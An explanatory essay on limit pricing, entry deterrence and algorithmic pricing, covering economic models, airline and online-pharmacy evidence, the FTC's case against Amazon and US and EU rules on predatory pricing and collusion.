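A firm considering entry cares mainly about what prices will be after it enters. An established firm can therefore deter it by making it expect low prices, either by charging less now or by threatening to charge less later. Economists have long doubted that such threats are believable, but a pricing algorithm might make them believable.

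### Bain's limit price

The economist Joe Bain argued in 1949 that a monopolist might charge less than its most profitable price because a high price would attract competitors. Economists call this limit pricing. In the 1950s Paolo Sylos Labini and Franco Modigliani made the idea precise by assuming that a newcomer expects the established firm to keep producing the same amount after entry.

Suppose a single firm serves a market that buys 100 − p units at price p. Each unit costs 10 to supply. A newcomer would sell an identical product and pay a fixed cost of 400 per period. With no threat of entry, the established firm earns its highest profit, 2,025, by selling 45 units at a price of 55.

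A newcomer that expects the established firm to keep selling its 45 units earns the most by adding 22.5 of its own. The price then falls to 32.50, and the newcomer earns 506, more than its fixed cost. If the established firm had been charging less and selling more, less demand would have been left for a second seller.

| Price before entry | Established firm's output | Its profit without entry | Expected price after entry | Newcomer's profit after fixed cost |
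|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 32.50 | 106 |
| 52 | 48 | 2,016 | 31 | 41 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,000 | 30 | 0 |
| 48 | 52 | 1,976 | 29 | −39 |

At a price of 50 the newcomer only breaks even, so a price one cent lower keeps it out. This costs the established firm about 25 per period. If the established firm charged 55 and the newcomer entered, it would lose half its profit.

### Why the newcomer may not believe it

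The weak point is the assumption that the established firm will keep producing 50 units after entry. Suppose the newcomer enters despite the low price and produces 20 units. The established firm earns 1,000 if it keeps producing 50, but 1,225 if it cuts back to 35, because the price rises to 45. A newcomer that foresees this will expect both firms to settle at 30 units each, where neither wants to change its output. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 900, which leaves the newcomer 500 after its fixed cost.

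The entrant would make a profit of 500 whether the price before entry was 50 or 55. The limit price therefore deters nobody, and the established firm might as well charge 55 until a competitor enters.

A firm that faces many possible entrants might fight the first few to warn off the rest. Reinhard Selten examined this in 1978 with a model of a chain that has a shop in each of 20 towns and faces one possible competitor in each, one town after another. With the numbers above, the chain earns 2,025 in a town it has to itself and 900 in a town it shares. If it fights by selling at cost, it earns nothing in that town and the newcomer loses 400. The chain would earn 18,000 in total if it shared all 20 towns, and 38,475 if fighting in the first town deterred every later competitor.

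But in the last town the chain has nobody left to warn, so it will share the market. The competitor in the nineteenth town knows this and sees that a fight there couldn't change what happens in the twentieth, so the chain will share there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every competitor enters. This is the chain-store paradox. Selten accepted the logic but said that in the chain's place he would fight anyway.

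In 1982 David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt among competitors is enough to make the threat credible. If competitors think there is a small chance that the chain always fights, even an ordinary chain gains by fighting early on, because this keeps them unsure. A chain whose prices were set by software that always fought, and that nobody could switch off, would be the kind of firm that competitors in these models think they might be facing.

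### A low price as a signal

In 1982, Milgrom and Roberts also gave a different reason for limit pricing. The newcomer may not know how efficient the established firm is, and may take a low price as a sign of efficiency.

Suppose that entry now costs 800 and that the established firm's unit cost is either 10 or zero. Before paying the entry cost, the newcomer would earn 900 if the established firm's unit cost is 10 and 711 if it is zero, so it would make a net profit of 100 in the first case and lose 89 in the second. The newcomer sees one period of prices before deciding whether to enter.

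A monopolist with no unit cost would normally charge 50. A high-cost firm gives up only 25 in profit by charging the same price. A newcomer stays out if it thinks the incumbent is at least 53% likely to have low costs, so a high-cost firm can keep away a competitor that could have made money.

When the newcomer is more sceptical, a low-cost firm has to charge a price that a high-cost firm wouldn't copy. Keeping the newcomer out is worth 1,125 to a high-cost firm in the next period, or 900 today if it values next period's dollar at 80 cents. Charging 25 instead of 55 would reduce its current profit by exactly 900. A price just below 25 therefore shows that costs are low, and a low-cost firm gains enough from keeping the newcomer out to justify the lost profit. The newcomer then stays out only when it would have lost money by entering, and customers pay lower prices in the meantime.

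Software that reprices every few minutes makes brief signals less convincing, since almost any firm can afford to charge 25 for an hour. The price would have to stay low long enough that imitating it would be too expensive for a high-cost firm.

### Southwest Airlines

Airlines provide the best-known evidence that established firms cut prices before a competitor arrives. *How Do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson, 2008) examines routes where Southwest, an American low-cost airline, already served both airports but did not yet fly between them. Southwest often started flying such routes soon afterwards, so the existing airlines had good reason to expect its entry.

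Incumbent airlines cut their fares significantly when Southwest threatened to enter a route. More than half of Southwest's total effect on their fares came before it had flown the route. Goolsbee and Syverson found mixed evidence on whether the airlines were trying to keep Southwest out or preparing to compete with it. An airline that expects a competitor to enter anyway may cut fares early to win loyal customers before the competitor arrives.

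In *A Model of Dynamic Limit Pricing with an Application to the Airline Industry*, Andrew Sweeting, James Roberts and Chris Gedge (2020) extended Milgrom and Roberts's theory to an airline that signals its costs repeatedly. They showed that signalling could produce fare cuts as large as those in the data. This makes limit pricing a plausible explanation for the cuts, but the model's fit doesn't rule out other explanations.

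### A rule in place of a decision

In Bain's theory, the established firm has to cut its price before anyone enters. If it could instead commit to responding when a rival enters, it could charge 55 until that happened without giving up any profit.

Suppose the incumbent's algorithm matches any newcomer's price within minutes. Whether this deters entry depends on which firm customers choose when prices are equal. If they split evenly, the newcomer can also charge 55, sell 22.5 units and earn 1,012 before its fixed cost of 400, so entry is profitable. If only 15% choose the newcomer, it earns at most 304 at any price the incumbent matches, which does not cover the fixed cost. The matching rule keeps out any newcomer that would win less than about 20% of sales at equal prices. Customers then keep paying 55, which is more than they would have paid under a limit price.

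Contestable-market theory, which William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig developed around 1982, assumes instead that a newcomer can undercut the established firm, take its customers and leave before it can react. If the fixed cost of 400 is a month's rent on equipment that the newcomer can return at any time, charging 54 would earn it 2,024 a month before rent, enough to cover the month's rent in six days. To deter entry, the established firm would have to charge about 14.70, which just covers its own costs if it pays the same rent. The threat of entry therefore makes a monopolist in a perfectly contestable market behave as if it had competitors.

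If an algorithm responds in ten minutes, the newcomer earns about 47 cents before it loses its price advantage. A new online shop can rent its software and warehouse space and give them up again, so it meets the condition in contestability theory that entry should carry little risk. But a fast algorithm can break another of the theory's conditions, that the entrant has time to profit from a lower price. Airlines were once a favourite example of contestability, because an aircraft can move to another route. The fare cuts on routes that Southwest threatened to enter are evidence against that example, since fares already held down to cost would have had little room to fall.

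### Whether anyone should believe the algorithm

A pricing rule deters a newcomer only if the newcomer knows about it before investing. Companies keep their pricing code secret, though competitors can still infer a lot about it from how quickly a website's prices follow other sellers' prices. They can't easily tell how the algorithm would respond to a new kind of competitor.

The rule also has to be hard to change for the threat to be credible. Even if an algorithm reprices a product every ten minutes, its owner can rewrite the algorithm in an afternoon. A retailer that applies one rule to millions of products may be reluctant to make exceptions, especially if other potential competitors are watching. Its investment in fast data collection and repricing is harder to undo than any particular rule.

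If the owner can rewrite the pricing rule, the threat is credible only if the rule is still worth following after a newcomer arrives. A rule of matching the newcomer's price often is. If the newcomer that attracts 15% of customers at equal prices cuts its price to 30, the established firm earns 1,190 by matching it and could lose most of its sales by refusing. A rule that dropped the price to 10 whenever anyone entered would be a much stronger threat, but following it would earn nothing, while sharing the market would earn 900. The manager would soon want to switch it off, so newcomers would have little reason to believe the threat, as in the chain-store paradox.

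The most believable rules are therefore mild ones, and they work mainly against newcomers that customers don't already prefer. Even a rule of matching the newcomer's price isn't believable against a competitor with much lower costs, because that competitor can price below the established firm's cost, and the established firm would then lose money on every sale by matching.

### A fast firm that wants its rival to charge more

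Faster pricing can also benefit a competitor. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) model two firms, one of which has an algorithm that reacts to the other's price. The slower firm can change its price only at the start of each period, and it maximizes only that period's profit, so ordinary collusion is impossible.

The result depends on the algorithm's speed advantage and on how long the firm keeps its pricing rule before reprogramming it. The speed advantage is the share of each period that remains after the algorithm has reacted. If one firm reprices every 15 minutes and the other every hour, this share is three quarters.

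Price matching is the simplest case. Suppose two firms compete in the invented market with the competitive benchmark of 40. Normally, a firm that cuts its price by a dollar gains two sales. If a faster rival matches the cut instantly, it gains only one. The slow firm then does best to charge 55, the joint-profit price, without any agreement or any thought for the future. The fast firm would earn more that day by charging 43.75 instead of matching, so it needs to commit to a matching rule it won't abandon.

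The fast firm can earn even more by programming a target. Its best rule in this market is to charge 53.43 as long as the slow firm charges 57.81, and otherwise to charge the most profitable price given what the slow firm charges. The table assumes that the fast firm reacts instantly. In the last two rows it also never changes its rule and cares only about long-run profit.

| | Fast firm's price | Slow firm's price | Fast firm's profit | Slow firm's profit |
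|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm is faster | 40 | 40 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Speed but no lasting rule | 40.54 | 42.14 | 1,865 | 1,808 |
| Speed and a matching rule | 55 | 55 | 2,025 | 2,025 |
| Speed and the best rule | 53.43 | 57.81 | 2,213 | 1,808 |

Under the best rule, the fast firm earns more than its share of a cartel's profits, and customers are slightly worse off than under a cartel. The slow firm goes along because its best alternative, charging 42.14, would earn it no more.

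The slow firm doesn't need to know about the algorithm. In a variant of the model, it sees only its own prices and profits and keeps moving its price in whichever direction raises its profits. Price cuts bring it few customers because the fast firm responds to them, so the slow firm learns to charge more. Brown and MacKay report in the current version of their abstract that prices rapidly reach the coercive outcome in simulations with a learning rival. This kind of learning can't deter entry, though, because a firm that hasn't entered yet has no sales to learn from.

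Supracompetitive prices may not require punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) treats the use of an algorithm as a commitment and finds that such prices can arise when both sellers maximise their own revenue and neither algorithm contains an explicit threat.

### Evidence from online pharmacies

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines from the five largest American online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed its prices once a day, and two changed theirs once a week, early on Sunday. The fastest quickly followed price changes by the slower ones. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers about 30% more.

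Brown and MacKay argue that slow retailers charge more because they have little to gain by cutting prices. In a letter to Britain's competition authority, they wrote that rivals would learn not to undercut a firm whose algorithm immediately responds with a further cut. Slow retailers might also charge more because their customers compare prices less, which would give these retailers less reason to buy fast software. When Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the data, they estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5%.

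### Keeping a rival in or keeping it out

The rules in the table would attract newcomers, since even the rule that is worst for the slow firm leaves that firm slightly better off than open competition would. These rules punish low prices, so they would not punish a newcomer that charges a high price.

The fast firm would still prefer to have no rival, because it would then pick up some of the rival's customers and earn 3,038. That is 1,238 more than it earns under open competition but only 825 more than when it can coerce the rival, so the ability to coerce a rival reduces the gain from excluding it.

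To exclude a newcomer, the algorithm would have to punish it for entering, whatever price the newcomer charged. If the fast firm sold at cost whenever it had a rival, the rival could earn at most 1,012, and few firms would enter. But the fast firm would earn nothing while it carried out the threat. Brown and MacKay assume that the rival is already in the market and that punishing it is profitable in the short run, so their results support concerns about high prices much more than concerns about exclusion.

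A price-matching rule can still exclude a company that competes only on price. The company needs low prices to attract its first customers, and may not survive if the incumbent matches every cut before any of them switch.

### The case against Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states accuse Amazon of using an algorithm in this way. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Jeff Wilke, who then ran Amazon's consumer business, devised a rule for the products that Amazon itself sells. Amazon would "never move first" in lowering a price. It would match any competitor's price change to the penny, up or down, so that discounts would cost competitors money without winning them customers. Wilke predicted that "prices will go up".

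The main example of a newcomer is Jet.com, an online superstore that charged sellers no commission. Amazon feared that Jet's prices could be 10–15% lower, so it matched prices on Jet's most popular products. It also removed sellers' offers from its Buy Box if the same goods cost less on Jet. Shoppers make nearly 98% of their Amazon purchases through this display. Less than three months after its launch, Jet stopped trying to beat other shops' prices and aimed only to match the lowest. Walmart bought Jet about a year after the launch and closed it in 2020.

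Amazon allegedly did much the same to Zulily, a retailer with about a hundredth of its sales. In late 2019 Zulily began showing its lower prices beside Amazon's. Amazon matched Zulily's price cuts until Zulily stopped selling some of the products. Within months, Zulily also stopped showing the comparison.

In both cases Amazon also penalised sellers, so neither shows what the algorithm did by itself. The FTC's example of the algorithm working alone involves Walmart, which in 2017 offered discounts to online customers who collected their orders from its shops. By Amazon's own estimate, Walmart discounted hundreds of thousands fewer products than planned. However, Walmart was an established retailer rather than a new entrant.

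Amazon denies that matching low prices could raise them. In a statement quoted by GeekWire, it said that "the FTC has it backwards" and that it would have to stop offering and highlighting many low prices if it lost the case. In a court brief, Amazon (2024) argued that the complaint did not identify any product for which anyone had paid a supracompetitive price. Amazon's argument holds when a competitor offers a discount, because Amazon's customers then pay less too. But the FTC's theory concerns the discounts that competitors never offer because they expect Amazon to match them. To test that theory, economists would need to compare prices on products that Amazon matched quickly with prices on similar products that it didn't.

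### Project Nessie

Another Amazon algorithm, Project Nessie, allegedly raised prices directly. It predicted which of Amazon's price increases other online shops would follow, then raised those prices. When the other shops followed, Amazon kept the higher prices. The FTC says this earned Amazon more than $1 billion in extra profit.

Unlike the coercion Brown and MacKay describe, Nessie had Amazon move first and rely on other shops, some with their own algorithms, to copy it. If the allegations are true, the program also helped those shops earn more and made it easier for a newcomer to undercut them all. ITIF (2024), a technology think tank that criticised the court for letting the case proceed, describes the alleged conduct as tacit coordination with rivals.

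Amazon's spokesman told Fortune (2023) that Nessie was meant to stop price matching from driving prices to unsustainably low levels, that it didn't work as intended and that Amazon scrapped it years ago. The FTC says Amazon only paused it. According to the allegations summarised in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Sealed Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss & Plaintiffs' Motion to Bifurcate* (2024), Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, and a senior executive asked about reviving it in January 2022. Nessie is a poor example of a commitment to respond to entry, because Amazon allegedly switched it off whenever journalists were paying attention.

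### Where the case stands

Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that price cuts are legal if prices stay above cost. Judge John Chun replied that the FTC was not accusing Amazon of predatory pricing, so the rule for such cases didn't settle the matter. He let all the federal claims proceed, including the one about Nessie. At that stage he had to assume the allegations were true, though Amazon denies them. In March 2025 he dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's consumer-protection claims about Nessie in the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Counts XIV, XV, and XIX* (2025).

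Chun will hear the case without a jury, starting on 29 March 2027 according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). That date may slip. In *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026), the California Attorney General expected the state's own pricing case against Amazon to reach trial in January 2027. A state judge has since called that unrealistic, and Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* reports that Amazon and the FTC disagree about whether the federal trial should move as well.

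Rhodes (2026) reports in *Price Fixing*, written for the news site El-Balad, that on 25 November 2026 Amazon and its opponents, the FTC and the states, answered each other's last major requests before trial. Replies are due on 23 December. The FTC and the states now say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Courthouse News reports that the trial will decide only whether Amazon broke the law, so any remedy would have to wait for later proceedings.

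## Targeted undercutting and predatory pricing by algorithm

Predatory pricing means sacrificing profit by cutting prices after a rival has entered, to drive the rival out and raise prices later. It differs from limit pricing, in which a firm cuts its price before anyone enters. Ordinary competition can also bankrupt a rival, but then the price cut makes sense for the firm even if the rival survives.

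### Why economists doubted that predation pays

In 1986 the US Supreme Court noted a consensus that predatory pricing schemes are "rarely tried, and even more rarely successful". Leslie (2023), in *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, sets out the reasoning behind this view. A predator has more customers than its rival, so it loses more money by selling below cost. Rivals may doubt it will keep accepting those losses. If they leave the market, they can return when the predator raises its prices, and the predator may never recoup its losses.

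Leslie argues that pricing algorithms weaken each of these objections. An algorithm can find a rival's customers and cut prices only for them, commit to a price war in ways that people can't, and offer new ways to recoup losses, such as locking customers in. The argument about commitment is weaker than the one about targeting, because it depends on others believing that the software is permanent, and an owner can usually rewrite it.

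In *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion*, Cheng and Nowag (2023) distinguish marginal customers, who would switch for a slightly better offer, from inframarginal customers, who would stay anyway. A firm with a single price has to lower it for both groups. A firm whose software can tell them apart can cut prices only for the marginal customers and fund the cuts with profits from the rest. A rival without such software has to respond by cutting prices for all its customers.

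### Thirty customers out of a hundred

Suppose an incumbent has 100 customers, who each buy one unit per period at a price of 50. Each unit costs 10, so the incumbent earns 4,000 per period. An entrant has the same unit cost and a fixed cost of 400 per period. It can reach only 30 of the customers, perhaps because it delivers in one part of the city. If the incumbent doesn't react, the entrant charges just under 50 and wins all 30.

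| Incumbent's response | Price for the 30 | Price for the other 70 | Incumbent's profit | Entrant's highest possible profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodate the entrant | 50 | 50 | 2,800 | 800 |
| Cut everyone's price | 20 | 20 | 1,000 | −100 |
| Cut only the 30 customers' price | 20 | 50 | 3,100 | −100 |

The last two rows assume that the incumbent keeps all its customers. The entrant would lose 100 even if it won all 30 at a price of 20, and 400 if it won none.

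Cutting everyone's price costs the incumbent 1,800 per period compared with accommodating the entrant. Once the entrant leaves, the incumbent earns 1,200 more per period than it would under accommodation, so it needs one and a half periods of monopoly to recover the loss from each period of price war. Cutting the price for only the 30 customers earns it 300 more than accommodation from the start, so it has no loss to recoup. The reduced price is still twice the unit cost.

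This is targeted undercutting: cutting prices only for the customers an entrant could win, while others pay the old price. It isn't predatory pricing as defined above, because the incumbent sacrifices nothing. A firm with no wish to drive anyone out might make the same cut, since keeping a customer at any price above 10 is better than losing them.

The threat to respond this way is also more believable than the threat of a price war in the chain-store paradox, because the incumbent does better by carrying it out than by giving in. An entrant that foresees the response will stay out of the market. All 100 customers then keep paying 50, and none of them receives the discount.

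The incumbent needs to know which customers to target. Each loyal customer who gets the discount by mistake costs it 30, so ten mistakes would wipe out the gain of 300. Missing some of the 30 target customers is worse. If the software misses four of them and the entrant can tailor its prices, the entrant can charge those four almost 50 each and cover its fixed cost. If the entrant has to charge everyone the same price, the software would have to miss more than ten for the entrant to cover that cost.

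Customers could also undermine the scheme. Cheng and Nowag note that people who knew the software had classed them as loyal might change their behaviour to get a better offer. In the example, each of the 70 loyal customers would save 30 by appearing to be one of the entrant's potential customers.

### When the price has to go below cost

A more efficient entrant is harder to drive out. Suppose the entrant's unit cost is 8 and it has no fixed cost. The incumbent now has to charge just under 8, losing about 2 on each unit. If it charges all 100 customers this price, it loses 200 instead of earning 2,800 by accommodating the entrant, a sacrifice of 3,000 per period. If it charges only the 30 this price, it still earns 2,740, a sacrifice of 60. Targeting therefore cuts the cost of this predatory pricing by a factor of 50.

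Whether the sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how soon another rival appears. Rey, Spiegel and Stahl (2025), in *A Dynamic Model of Predation*, model an incumbent that faces one possible entrant after another. When a rival enters, the incumbent decides whether to accommodate or attack it, and the rival then decides whether to stay. They compare the cost of an attack with its benefit:

λ = (profit when sharing the market − profit during the attack) / (monopoly profit − profit when sharing the market)

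In the example, λ is 3,000/1,200, or 2.5, if the incumbent cuts everyone's price, and 60/1,200, or 0.05, if it targets the 30. When a newcomer can recover its entry costs in a single period, new rivals keep coming, and attacking each of them pays if

λ ≤ (1 − β)δ / (1 − (1 − β)δ)

where β is the chance that a new rival appears in any period and δ is the value today of a dollar of next period's profit. If δ is 0.9, cutting everyone's price pays only if β is below about 21%. The targeted cut pays for any β up to nearly 95%. The classic objection that new rivals will prevent recoupment is therefore strong against a general price war and weak against a precisely targeted one.

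A newcomer that can't recover its entry costs in one period stays out if it expects an attack. The incumbent then keeps its monopoly permanently, and attacking is profitable for any λ up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 9 in the example.

The incumbent's speed matters because a period in this model lasts as long as the incumbent takes to react. Rey and colleagues mention that the chipmaker Qualcomm took about nine months to respond to a new competitor, Icera, and American Airlines took about five months to respond to Vanguard Airlines. Software that responds within minutes shortens the period so much that rivals who would otherwise keep trying to enter the market could stop trying altogether.

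The outcome also depends on what firms expect. A rival that expects only one price war may wait it out, which makes the war pointless, but one that expects more will leave at once, which makes attacking worthwhile. Rey and colleagues show that both outcomes can occur in the same market, so an incumbent with a reputation for automatic retaliation might not need to retaliate often.

### Algorithms that learn to drive out a rival

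Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, tested whether pricing algorithms would learn predation when their only goal was to maximise profit. They used a model that Selten published in 1965, in which customers move gradually towards cheaper sellers. A firm with demand D that charges p sells D − p units, and its demand in the next round is

new D = D + average price − own price

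The researchers allowed firms to exit. A firm leaves for good when its demand falls below its unit cost, because it can no longer sell anything at a profit. The remaining firms then take over its customers.

Three firms played for four rounds, each starting with a demand of 1. Two had a unit cost of 0.80, and the researchers varied the third firm's cost from 0.42 to 0.95. If the third firm's cost is 0.51 and each firm charges its own cost, the average price is about 0.70, and each high-cost firm's demand falls by about 0.10 per round. After three rounds its demand is 0.71, and it has to leave.

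Each firm set its prices with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning on 20 million simulated games per run. The researchers then searched a grid of alternative strategies for any that would have earned a firm more, and found that no firm could have gained more than 0.032 over the whole game. For the third firm, when its costs were lowest, this was at most about 5% of the best profit it could have made. The strategies were therefore close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no firm can gain by changing its strategy alone.

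When the third firm had a very large cost advantage, it drove out both rivals. With a smaller advantage, it drove out one and shared the market with the other. All three firms stayed when their costs were similar, and the other two drove out the third when its costs were much higher. When the third firm's cost was 0.51, it charged little more than that until one rival left, which happened by the third round. The two remaining firms then raised their prices. The results were similar under both learning methods tested, and whether or not the firms could see one another's demand.

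Predation sometimes raised total welfare, because inefficient firms left the market and customers gained more from the early price cuts than they lost later. Pieroth and colleagues measured the gain against a market where firms had to stay even at a loss. The game also ended after four rounds, so the survivors had little time to charge high prices, and a longer game might have produced a less favourable result.

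In the model, no firm can charge less than its unit cost, and firms have no other costs, so none of the price wars in these experiments would count as predatory under the cost tests that American and European courts use. The experiments show that algorithms can learn to drive out a less efficient rival, but they don't test targeting, because each firm charged all its customers the same price.

### Diapers.com and Uber's "Hell"

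The journalist Brad Stone gave the best-known account of Amazon's price war with Diapers.com in a 2013 book. Amazon reportedly cut its diaper prices by up to 30% after the site's owner, Quidsi, turned down a takeover approach, and Quidsi noticed that when it changed its prices, Amazon changed its own to follow. Quidsi's executives estimated that Amazon would lose $100 million on diapers over three months.

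Amazon bought Quidsi in 2010 for about $545 million, after the FTC reviewed the purchase and let it proceed. Amazon allegedly sold below cost to force the sale, but no court has decided whether it did, and the $100 million figure was a competitor's estimate. Amazon offered its lower prices to everyone who bought diapers rather than targeting a rival's customers, so the episode resembles the general price cut in the example more than the selective one.

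ITIF's *The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (2023) argues that the cost of entry can't have been prohibitive, because Diapers.com and several store chains had started selling diapers online. If so, Amazon would have found it hard to recoup its losses by raising prices. But Diapers.com entered before the price war, and a later start-up would have known how that war ended. Large store chains could also survive a long price war more easily than a start-up.

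Uber's "Hell" programme targeted individual drivers rather than passengers. According to Cheng and Nowag, Uber collected data on which drivers were available through a competitor's app and matched it with its own records to find people who drove for both companies. It then sent those drivers more trips and offered them bonuses for completing a certain number of rides per week. The drivers didn't know why they were getting better treatment.

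To keep its drivers, the competitor could have raised everyone's pay, recruited more people or demanded exclusivity, but each option would have cost it more than the selective bonuses cost Uber. Losing drivers would also have made its passengers wait longer. Cheng and Nowag take these details from an April 2017 press report, not a court's findings. The programme is evidence that a company can use data to single out the people a rival depends on, but not that Uber charged passengers predatory prices or that the competitor lost much business.

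### What American and European law prohibit

Since the Supreme Court's *Brooke Group* judgment of 1993, a plaintiff in the United States has had to prove that the defendant priced below an appropriate measure of cost and had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. After Vanguard began flying between Dallas–Fort Worth and Kansas City, American Airlines cut its fares on that route by more than 25% and added flights. The Department of Justice sued American for predatory pricing but lost because the fares were above cost.

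The EU's predatory pricing rules apply only to dominant firms and don't require proof of recoupment. The most recent official account is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which has applied since October. The Commission compares a firm's prices with its average variable cost, which covers only costs that change with output, and its average total cost, which also includes fixed costs.

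Suppose the incumbent in the example has fixed costs of 400, or 4 per customer. Its average variable cost is 10, so its average total cost is 14. The table shows how the law would treat three prices for the 30 customers if a court considered only those customers.

| Price for the 30 | Compared with the incumbent's costs | United States | European Union, if the incumbent is dominant |
|---|---|---|---|
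| 20 | Above average total cost | Lawful | Not predatory |
| 12 | Between the two measures | Depends on the court's measure of cost | Predatory if part of a plan to eliminate or reduce competition |
| 8 | Below average variable cost | Unlawful if recoupment is likely enough | Predatory |

The outcome of a case can depend on which customers' prices are compared with costs. If the incumbent charges the 30 customers 8 and the others 50, its average price is 37.40, far above its costs. The Commission allows investigators to test prices separately for each customer, and it describes "selective predation" as effective because charging only some customers low prices limits the predator's losses. The Commission used a separate test for two strategically important customers when it fined Qualcomm in 2019 for selling chips below cost to eliminate Icera. The EU's General Court upheld the approach in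 2024.

For prices between the two cost measures, the Commission has to prove that the dominant firm planned to eliminate a competitor. It can use internal emails or indirect evidence, including the targeting itself. A dominant firm can't excuse a price that breaks these rules by showing that it only matched a competitor. Price-matching software could therefore put the firm in breach by automatically following a newcomer's price below the firm's own costs.

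An earlier draft of the European Commission's guidelines presumed that several practices, including predatory pricing, excluded competitors. White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines* (2026) describes the final text as a partial retreat from this approach. The change may make little difference for predatory pricing, because the Commission still considers proof of predatory prices sufficient to show that competition was distorted.

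A conditional discount can exclude a rival even if the average price looks high. Suppose a business customer needs 100 units and could buy 30 of them from an entrant. The incumbent charges 50 per unit but offers 24% off everything if the customer buys at least 90 units. All 100 units cost 3,800 with the discount, while 70 units cost 3,500 without it. The customer saves only 300 by moving 30 units to the entrant, so the entrant has to charge less than 10 per unit to win them.

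The Commission makes this kind of calculation for rebates and regards individually tailored rebates as generally more likely to exclude rivals. Until now, a firm has had to negotiate such deals one customer at a time. Cheng and Nowag expect algorithms to make them cheap enough to offer to many customers.

Abbott (2026), in *Competing Too Well*, objects that the guidelines leave the Commission considerable room to decide when vigorous competition becomes unlawful. That criticism is fair for rebates, where the Commission lists eight factors to weigh and doesn't always require a cost test. It applies less to simple price cuts, since the Commission accepts that a price above average total cost can't be predatory.

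### Whether to drop the recoupment test

Cheng and Nowag argue that targeting makes recoupment so much easier that proving it may be unnecessary in some cases. Rey and colleagues think that recoupment is the right thing to examine and that comparing prices with costs is misleading. In their model, pricing below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient to drive a rival out.

In the example, dropping the recoupment test would make a price of 8 easier to challenge, but a price of 20 would remain lawful because it is above cost. Any recoupment test also needs a measure of what the predator gave up. At 20, the incumbent earns 900 less than before entry but 300 more than it would by accommodating the entrant. Cheng and Nowag cite the economist Steven Salop, who argues that the right comparison is with a market in which the entrant survives, a standard by which the incumbent has given up nothing.

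### Who gets the discount

Price cuts benefit the customers who receive them, even if the firm is trying to exclude a rival. Rey and colleagues find that a ban on predation can reduce welfare when new rivals appear often, because customers would otherwise benefit from frequent price wars. Suppose customers' welfare is 60 under monopoly, 80 when two firms share the market and 100 during a price war, and that entry costs are negligible. A ban makes customers worse off if a new rival appears in more than half of all periods.

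This defence is weaker when the price cuts are targeted. If only 30% of customers benefit from the price war, customer welfare during it is 72 instead of 100. Customer welfare would be 80 if the two firms shared the market, so in this case a ban never makes customers worse off. Targeting makes predation cheaper for the incumbent partly because fewer customers get the low price.

A ban on selective discounts can also weaken competition. If the incumbent in the main example had to charge everyone the same price and wasn't willing to sacrifice profit, it would keep charging 50 and let the entrant have the 30 customers. The entrant would survive, but it could charge them almost 50. Customers would gain little until the entrant could reach more of them.

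The legal scholar Aaron Edlin proposed a different rule in 2002, under which a monopolist would have to freeze its prices for 12 to 18 months if an entrant charged at least 20% less. In the example, the entrant could charge 40 and earn 500 per period, and its customers would save 10 each. To prevent evasion, the freeze would have to cover personal coupons as well as list prices.

In 1979 Baumol suggested restricting what the incumbent does after the rival leaves. If the incumbent couldn't raise its price again, cutting everyone's price to 20 would make it permanently earn less than if it had accommodated the entrant. But the rule wouldn't deter the targeted cut, because the incumbent earns more that way than by accommodating the entrant, however long the cut lasts.

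All this may matter little if firms can't yet target customers precisely. Antonie, Bruno and colleagues (2025), who work for an economic consulting firm, write in *Personalized Pricing* that individual prices don't seem to be widespread, partly because companies fear a backlash from customers and regulators. They say personalised prices can bring new customers into a market, but they list targeted predation among the risks. Cheng and Nowag agree that individual pricing is still more theoretical than real.

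Targeted undercutting does not require an individual price for every customer, however. Qualcomm aimed its low prices at two customers, and American Airlines cut its fares on the route that Vanguard had entered. If a new rival delivers in only one district, an incumbent could use postcodes to offer lower prices only to customers there.

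## What the law treats as collusion, and the remedies proposed

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A firm that decides alone to charge a high price doesn't break this law, even if it expects its competitors to do the same. Plaintiffs in a case about shared pricing software therefore have to show that the firms made an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade.

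### What counts as an agreement

Firms can agree without writing or saying anything. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotels in Atlantic City, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit looked for a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Similar behaviour isn't enough to show this, because competitors who face the same demand often act alike. Plaintiffs without direct evidence also need "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs that the firms had exchanged assurances.

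In the invented market, firms with good forecasts would each raise their price from 40 to 50 when demand is strong (a = 130), so that increase does not suggest collusion. But if every rival charges 70, a firm earns 3,600 by matching them and 4,050 by cutting its price to 55. By staying at 70 it gives up 450, which looks like conduct against its own interest. However, it may be staying at 70 only because it fears that rivals would retaliate, which is tacit collusion and legal. The Third Circuit accepts that in markets with few sellers, the plus factor of acting against self-interest may show only that the firms watch one another.

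When competitors share a provider, the plaintiffs must show an agreement among the competitors themselves, known as the rim. If that agreement fixes prices, it is illegal per se, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that prices rose, and the firms can't defend themselves by showing that the software made good forecasts.

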